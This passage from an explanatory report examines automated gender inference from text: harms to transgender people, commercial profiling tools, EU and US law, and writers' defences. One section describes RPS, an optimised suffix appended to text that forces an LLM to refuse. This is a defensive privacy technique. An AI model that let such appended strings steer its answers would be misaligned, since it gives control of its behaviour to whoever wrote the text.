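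Passing on a false label can do some harm even when most readers don't believe it, and the harm reaches transgender people with no connection to the accused. The effect was small, and Brewer measured it immediately after a single post. The experiment did not measure what happens to the person accused.

### Fears about a tool meant to help

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MISGENDERMENDER*, asked people who are often misgendered about proposed software that would protect them by finding text that misgenders someone and, where appropriate, correcting it. The 33 respondents were US adults who were not cisgender or had at some point changed the pronouns or other gendered words they use for themselves.

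More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering automatically. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media.

The system would need a record of each person's gender and pronouns. Respondents also feared that others could use this record to profile and target vulnerable people, or that it might out someone by accident. A reader who sees the system change "she" to "he" learns that the person's gender has been in question. Some respondents feared that automatic correction would make hostile people look like allies.

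These fears concern a database of genders that people declared themselves, not software that guesses gender. The survey also doesn't report how many of the 33 raised each point, and the researchers recruited partly through Queer in AI, whose members probably know more about such systems than most people. But gender inference could produce a similar database without asking anyone, and people could not choose to leave their names out.

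Hossain and colleagues responded by testing their system only on 30 public figures who had openly stated their gender. Annotators judged that 6.8% of the X posts and 22% of the YouTube comments about these people misgendered them. For people with a deadname (a birth name that a transgender person no longer uses), half of the searches used that name, which probably raised both figures. Still, misgendering is common once the public knows that someone is transgender.

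### Profiling tools for sale

Until recently, people had no easy way to see all of a stranger's YouTube comments. In May 2025, 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* described a service that collected a user's comments from across the site and had an LLM write a profile of them. The service cost about $20 a month and was advertised as covering 1.4 billion users and 20 billion comments.

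The report included guesses about where a commenter lived, which languages they spoke and what their politics were. 404 Media tried the service on a randomly chosen commenter and within seconds had a paragraph that linked them to Italy and mentioned their comments on masculinity. 404 Media doesn't mention the service guessing gender, though an LLM that can infer these other traits from comments can usually attempt that too.

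The developer said the service was for police, private investigators and journalists, and that it checked customers it considered suspicious. 404 Media got access within minutes with an email address and a credit card, and nobody asked what the account was for. When asked for an example of a customer who had been removed, the developer mentioned one who had used a temporary email address.

404 Media saw evidence that harassment-focused communities had used the same developer's other tools, which search people's activity on gaming and streaming sites. This is the closest documented link between consumer profiling software and harassment. The tools look up what people wrote, and there is no sign that anyone used them to guess gender.

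The YouTube tool later closed. Indicator, a publication on online deception, found a notice that gave a lack of financing as the reason, so neither YouTube nor a regulator seems to have forced it to shut. Similar software remains easy to find. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Reddit Profiler* lists a free program that uses AI to describe a Reddit user's identity, behaviour and psychology, and it can apparently run on the computer of the person using it.

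Another tool both labeled people and contacted them. 404 Media's *Student Makes Tool That Identifies ‘Radicals’ on Reddit* describes a program that searched for certain keywords, gave each user a "radical score" and sent AI bots to talk them out of their views. The student meant to help people, and the labels had nothing to do with gender, but a harasser could use the same method to label users by gender and send them abusive messages.

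### What software adds to guessing by eye

Harassers have never needed software to guess someone's gender. Members of Exploit did it from two thank-yous. A much worse case began in January 2020, when an online magazine published a science fiction story whose title came from a meme that mocks transgender people. The author was unknown, and some readers decided from the story that a man or a troll had written it. She was a transgender woman who had not come out publicly. Under that pressure she outed herself, and the magazine withdrew the story at her request.

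No program could have made this worse by being more accurate. The readers were wrong, they were confident, and there were many of them.

The reply is also right about women who are open about their gender, since a harasser learns nothing new about them from a program. For those who hide it, the difference is partly scale. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members are women and 59 of them hide their gender, the same share as in the Reach3 survey. Someone reading the forum can easily find the other 41. A tool that recognises 80% of women and 80% of men would label about 47 of the hidden women as female, along with 180 men.

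That list would disappoint an investigator, because 180 of the 227 people on it are men. The wrong guesses don't matter to a harasser who sends every account the same abusive message. The message still reaches the 47 women, whose gender is no longer hidden, and the men also receive abuse meant for women.

Software might also make a guess more convincing, as some of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees feared. Nobody seems to have tested whether forum members are more likely to believe a software result such as "female, 82%" than another member's hunch. Brewer's false caption appealed to forensics, but the experiment compared it with a neutral caption rather than the same accusation in plainer words, so it can't show whether the scientific language mattered.

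Compared with guessing by eye, automated inference most clearly adds access to old posts. A person mostly sees what is in front of them, while the YouTube service could gather comments that a user had left under unrelated videos over many years. A woman who starts hiding her gender after being harassed can change her username and watch her words from then on, but her earlier comments remain. A transgender person's full history may include years of posts from before they came out, and collecting these alongside recent ones could out them to someone who had seen only their current account.

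## Legal limits and practical safeguards

EU law limits what organisations may do with a software guess about a writer's gender, but it doesn't forbid the guessing itself. The main limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies but not purely personal activity. It therefore offers little protection against a harasser who runs a profiling program at home, at least until they publish the result.

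### Whether a guess is personal data

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A "female" label that a platform stores beside a named account seems to fit that definition easily, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues say it is unclear whether inferred data are personal data. The GDPR lets users ask a company which gender it inferred, get meaningful information about how it did so, and have a wrong label corrected, but these rights apply only if the label counts as personal data.

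An analyst who labels pseudonymous accounts may not be able to identify anyone from a forum nickname alone, but that defence gets weaker as profiling software improves. Du and colleagues used inferred traits, including gender, to get from a Reddit account to a single LinkedIn candidate.

### When a guess reveals something more sensitive

The GDPR sets stricter conditions for a fixed list of special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. The list does not include gender, presumably because the drafters saw it as ordinary information that appears on most forms and passports, and relied on separate sex discrimination laws to prevent its misuse.

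A gender guess can still reveal special category data, such as sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that processing which allows such information to be revealed counts as processing a special category, as a post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series explains. If a program labels a writer male and the same profile notes that he mentions his husband, the two entries together reveal his sexual orientation, so the company would need an exception such as his explicit consent.

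Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. The writer published the remark about his husband but not the guess about his gender, so the exception probably does not cover the combination of the two.

The list doesn't include gender identity either, which leaves a gap in protection for transgender people. A "female" label beside a record that says "male" suggests that the writer is transgender. A court might treat the mismatch as health data if it pointed to medical treatment, but many transgender people have no such treatment.

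Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues read the EU's Digital Services Act as requiring platforms to disclose how gender inference affects what users see and whether users can change it. The largest platforms must also offer at least one recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Neither requirement prevents platforms from inferring users' gender.

### A train ticket

The French rail company SNCF Connect used to make online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before they could buy a ticket. Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

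The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarises the *Mousse* ruling of 9 January 2025 (C-394/23), which concerned SNCF Connect's requirement that customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The company could not justify this requirement by its contract with the customer, because it did not need to know passengers' gender to carry them and could use neutral wording. It might have relied on its legitimate interest in personalised messages, but not if it did not tell customers about that interest, if it collected more data than strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, for instance because the practice could expose some of them to discrimination over their gender identity.

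The Conseil d'État applied the ruling on 31 July, according to ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*. In *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional*, the court says that gender-based services don't justify demanding a title from every passenger.

A company that guesses gender to choose a greeting has a weaker case than SNCF Connect had, since the rail customers at least knew what they had told the company. The ruling is less decisive for advertising, because an advertiser can argue that selling cosmetics, unlike greeting a customer, requires some idea of gender. But the advertiser would still have to tell people that it infers their gender, and many of the X users in the earlier survey were surprised to learn that the platform had assigned them one.

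### Correcting a wrong label

VP, an Iranian refugee, received asylum in Hungary in 2014 because of their transgender identity. VP's medical certificates gave their gender identity as male, but the asylum authority registered them as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided on 13 March 2025, the CJEU ruled that a national authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity (CJEU, *GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). Whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify the person, the entry would appear to refer to the gender they live in, not the one assigned at birth. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery.

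The formal ruling in the CJEU's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) covers national authorities that keep public registers. Its reasoning probably extends to companies, which also have to correct inaccurate data, but they could use the test of purpose in their defence. X might argue that its label exists only to predict which advertisements someone will respond to, so a man who clicks on the same advertisements as most women is accurately labelled "female" for that purpose. X calls the field "Gender" in its settings, which would weaken this argument.

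Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has accepted a similar argument about a state register. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) describes a transgender woman who asked for her "sex" entry in the population register to be changed from male to female. The court held that the register takes this entry from the birth register, so it records sex at birth and is not inaccurate.

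Szabó thinks the Kúria's decision breaches EU law because the population register exists to identify people in their present lives. He advised the claimant's lawyer and published the first summary of the judgment, which is itself unpublished, so the Kúria's reasoning may be stronger than he presents it. The claimant's side plans to go to the Hungarian Constitutional Court.

The CJEU has since supported transgender people on different grounds, ruling on 12 March 2026 that a member state must let citizens who have exercised their right to free movement change their gender data, according to Agence Europe's *EU country must allow citizen who has exercised right to free movement*. The ruling helps with passports but does not affect the gender labels that platforms assign.

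A right to correction doesn't help people who would rather not reveal their gender. Under the GDPR, though, anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The person doesn't have to say whether the inferred gender was right.

### What police may do with a guess

The GDPR doesn't govern criminal investigations. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 does, through the national laws that implement it.

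Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that harm someone legally or affect them significantly, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. The rule probably doesn't apply when an analyst reads "female, 82%" from a gender analyser and crosses the men off a list of suspects, because a person made that decision.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the same article prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories. Gender is not among the Directive's categories either, so a woman whom police single out because of a gender guess would have to rely on other equality law.

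Article 7 may be the most useful in practice. It requires police, as far as possible, to keep data based on facts separate from data based on personal assessments. A gender label produced by software is much closer to an assessment, so a careful force would record it as an estimate, name the tool, and keep it out of the field for the suspect's sex.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans a few uses. One ban, in force since 2 February 2025, covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodily or behavioural data. It applies only if the system infers their race, politics, beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

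A tool that infers gender from text falls outside this ban for two separate reasons. Gender is not on the list, and sorting people by their social media activity is not biometric categorisation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* lists keystroke patterns among the biometric data the Act covers, so a program that inferred someone's sexual orientation from their typing rhythm could be illegal. One that inferred it from the words they typed would fall outside this ban.

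Another ban in force, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. It would apply to a system that rated forum members as likely criminals from their writing style alone, with inferred gender as one input. A tool that guesses the gender of whoever wrote a particular ransom note would fall outside the ban, since that crime has already happened.

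The rules that best fit this second tool do not yet apply. The Act classes systems that police use to profile people during investigations as high-risk, so they will need suitable test data, documented accuracy and human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, a police force in the EU can use a gender analyser without meeting any of these rules, though the Directive still applies.

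### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends largely on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act is clearer than EU law that inferences used to build a profile of someone count as personal information, and it lets residents have inaccurate information corrected. Oregon's privacy law lists a person's status as transgender or non-binary as sensitive data, which would close the gap described above.

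But these laws apply to companies and not to police. They also exempt much of what people have published themselves, though not necessarily inferences drawn from it. Federal investigators still face constitutional limits, but no federal statute sets profiling rules like the Directive's. Agencies can also relax their own internal rules, as the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office did in 2025.

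### Asking people, or not guessing

The law thus leaves much to the judgment of whoever runs the tool. The simplest safeguard is to ask people their gender, offer options beyond male and female, and let them decline. This reduces coverage, since some people, like the rejected job applicants in the earlier audit, may not answer. Asking also creates a record that can leak.

Not inferring gender avoids both mislabeling people and exposing them, and it often has fewer drawbacks than it seems to. SNCF Connect can greet everyone in the same way, and an investigator can write "they". Advertisers lose some precision but can still target people by their interests. The main loss is to fairness audits, which may need imputed gender to find discrimination in records that don't list gender.

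### Unknown answers and group figures

A tool that must guess gender can at least return "unknown" when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example of a forum with 100 women among 1,000 members, a tool that was right about 80% of the women and 80% of the men labelled 260 accounts female, of which 80 belonged to women. Suppose a more cautious setting labels only 40% of each group and is right about 95% of those. It would label 56 accounts female, of which 38 would belong to women.

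The list is now 68% women instead of 31%, and it leaves out 62 of the forum's women. A researcher could reasonably accept that loss, but the 38 women still on the list are easier to find than before. The "unknown" label therefore protects people much better against wrong labels than against correct ones.

The setting also needs a trustworthy confidence score. In Lee's test of exam answers, the two least accurate models were among the most confident, so accepting only confident answers would have kept many of their mistakes.

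Reporting only totals for a group means that nobody is treated according to an individual label, but totals reported with their uncertainty are often too vague to be interesting. Trend Micro's tool labelled 15 of 50 accounts on XSS female, and sampling error alone makes that compatible with anything from 19% to 44%. If the tool recognised exactly 80% of women and 80% of men, correcting for its errors would lower the estimate from 30% to 17% and widen the range to between 0% and 40%. Uncertainty about the 80% would widen it further. Such data can support only a range about this wide.

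Group statistics can also expose people when the group is tiny. If a company reports the average pay of its non-binary staff and has only one non-binary employee, it has published that person's salary. Organisations usually avoid this by leaving out figures for very small groups, which makes those groups invisible again.

### Testing on the site itself

Because accuracy varies so much between sites, the operator of a tool needs to test it on text from the site where it will be used, written by people whose gender is known, and to count errors separately for each group. The advocacy group Global Action for Trans Equality (GATE) asks AI companies to publish error rates by group in its *Submission for the Call for Inputs to the 2026 Thematic Report* (2025), which it sent to a UN working group.

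This is expensive. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, a tester needs roughly 250 people from each group. The table shows how many users the tester would have to survey at random to find them, based on the shares that Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found on X.

| Group | Share of users surveyed | Users to survey for about 250 members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 47.1% | 520 |
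| Non-binary people | 3.1% | 7,900 |
| People who described their identity as transgender | 0.7% | 35,000 |

This assumes that everyone answers. A tester could recruit non-binary and transgender people through their communities, which is far cheaper. But as with the ten women in Trend Micro's test, people who are open about their gender may not write like those who aren't.

The test also produces a list of transgender and non-binary users with samples of their writing, which someone hostile would want. The tester should delete it immediately after counting the errors. EU law has recently become more permissive of such testing. The Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using certain data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

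An analyst studying a hacking forum can't check the tool's results against self-reported gender, because members won't state their gender to a researcher. The analyst should report that the tool's accuracy is unknown.

### Keeping guesses away from suspects

Police forces could adopt a rule that a gender guess may never add someone to a list of suspects or remove them from it. Investigators could still use the guess to decide whom to check first, which provides nearly all of its benefit. They would lose only the small amount of time spent checking people they would otherwise have dropped.

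Contextual bias could still undermine the rule, even if every man stays on the list. Police forces could prevent this by withholding the gender label from whoever compares the writing. That requires a second person, and small units may not have one.

### Hiding gender by rewriting

The protections described so far depend on the people who hold the text. Writers can also try to protect themselves, but they first need to know what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 US adults, who each saw four short texts and estimated which of eight traits, including sex, an LLM could infer from them.

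On average, participants spotted the revealing trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely did. Sex was among the traits on which participants did only slightly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues then told participants which trait the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. An LLM could no longer infer the trait from 28% of the rewrites. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded with at most 24% of the texts in which it found something to replace.

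Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 63% for deleting it. These rates are higher than the 28% success rate because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates themselves. For gender, changing "my husband" to "my partner" presumably helps more than rewording the sentence around it.

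The texts were synthetic and about other people, so participants may have tried less hard than they would for themselves. But they were also told what to hide, an advantage that real writers lack.

### What LLM rewriting does to gender

Many people already use an LLM to improve their writing, which changes their apparent gender whether they want it to or not. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict traits from people's original texts. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish the texts and reran the classifiers. The gender test used 710 texts, apparently from members of the US Congress.

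Polishing lowered the classifiers' average F1 score for gender from 0.69 to 0.62. Random guessing would score about 0.50, so polishing removed roughly a third of their advantage over chance. It also shifted their guesses slightly towards "male", though much less than it shifted predictions of political affiliation towards "Democrat". Polishing therefore biases the guesses as well as making them less accurate.

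Editing with an LLM makes a woman who hides her gender on a forum slightly harder to identify. But a transgender woman who asks an LLM to fix her grammar becomes slightly more likely to be labelled male, and she isn't told. Researchers who track the share of women on a site could also measure a decline as members adopt chatbots, even if nobody has left.

The protection is probably weaker than the figures suggest. Sourati and colleagues didn't retrain the classifiers on polished text, and doing so might recover part of the lost signal. The models are also old, and congressional language is very different from the language of forum posts.

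### A defence built for the purpose

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that, unlike neutral polishing, is designed to hide traits a model could infer from text. In its first part, called TRACE, one model finds the words that contribute most to a guess and another explains step by step how it would infer the trait. An LLM then rewrites those parts of the text, and the process repeats.

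The second part, RPS, leaves the text alone and adds a short string of characters at the end. A program repeatedly changes the string at random and keeps whichever version makes the target model most likely to begin its reply with a refusal such as "I cannot".

The results below are for one target model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and show the percentage of correct guesses on synthetic comments.

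| Trait | No defence | TRACE | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 53% | 0% |
| Location | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% | 0% |

TRACE looks much less effective for gender than for location because 53% accuracy is about what random guessing between two answers achieves, which leaves hardly anything more to remove. The 0% for RPS overstates its protection because it counts refusals as wrong answers. An attacker who gets no answer can still guess and be right half the time.

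Finding the string for RPS requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could only build it for models that anyone can download. Strings built for some Llama models worked on others, but someone collecting posts could presumably delete an odd string from the end of each one first.

TRACE also works against closed models, but it lowers the quality of the text somewhat. An LLM judge scored the rewritten texts 87 out of 100 for keeping their meaning and readability when GPT-4o did the rewriting, and 81 when GPT-3.5 did. The writer also has to send the original text to whoever runs the rewriting model. None of these methods changes what a person has already posted.

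### Banning it or regulating it

Access Now and other organisations want governments to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. In *Computers are binary, people are not*, Leufer argues on Access Now's behalf that the technology takes away people's chance to say who they are, can't represent non-binary people, and can have fatal consequences when police or officials use it. Making it more accurate wouldn't solve these problems, and Leufer thinks no adjustment is likely to make it less harmful for transgender and non-binary people.

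His examples include billboards in the São Paulo metro that claimed to detect passengers' gender, a social app for women that checked selfies, and a Spotify patent on inferring gender from speech. Access Now defines the technology as analysing a person's name, looks, voice or movement. This definition omits writing, so a ban based on it would leave every tool in the Reddit and Tumblr audit legal. Campaigners were responding to cameras in public places, which people can't avoid, and probably didn't mean to approve of tools that analyse text.

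The argument applies fairly well to text, and in one respect it is stronger. Passengers can at least see a billboard, but a forum member sees no sign that an analyst has pasted their posts into a website.

GATE asks governments for human rights assessments of AI systems in policing and public services, and for protection of online anonymity. It wants companies to add self-determined and non-binary options to identification tools, which assumes some of those tools will continue to exist. GATE also credits the AI Act with prohibiting biometric categorisation that infers gender identity. The Act's list of prohibited inferences includes sexual orientation but not gender identity, so advocates may be counting on a protection that doesn't exist.

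A weakness of regulated use is that most safeguards rely on the operator's good faith. A state that wants to find transgender people won't publish its error rates. But a ban wouldn't stop that state either, or a harasser running a free model on their own computer. Both approaches mainly affect companies, researchers and police forces that intend to follow the law.

The defensible uses that Dong and Wang describe concern groups, while most of the harms come from labelling individuals. There is little evidence that labelling individuals by gender from their writing has ever solved a case, so banning it would hinder investigators very little. In the EU, lawmakers could do this by adding gender to the AI Act's list of traits that may not be inferred from biometric data, and by extending the ban to text. They would also need an exception for audits, because even an auditor who reports only totals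 has to label each person first.
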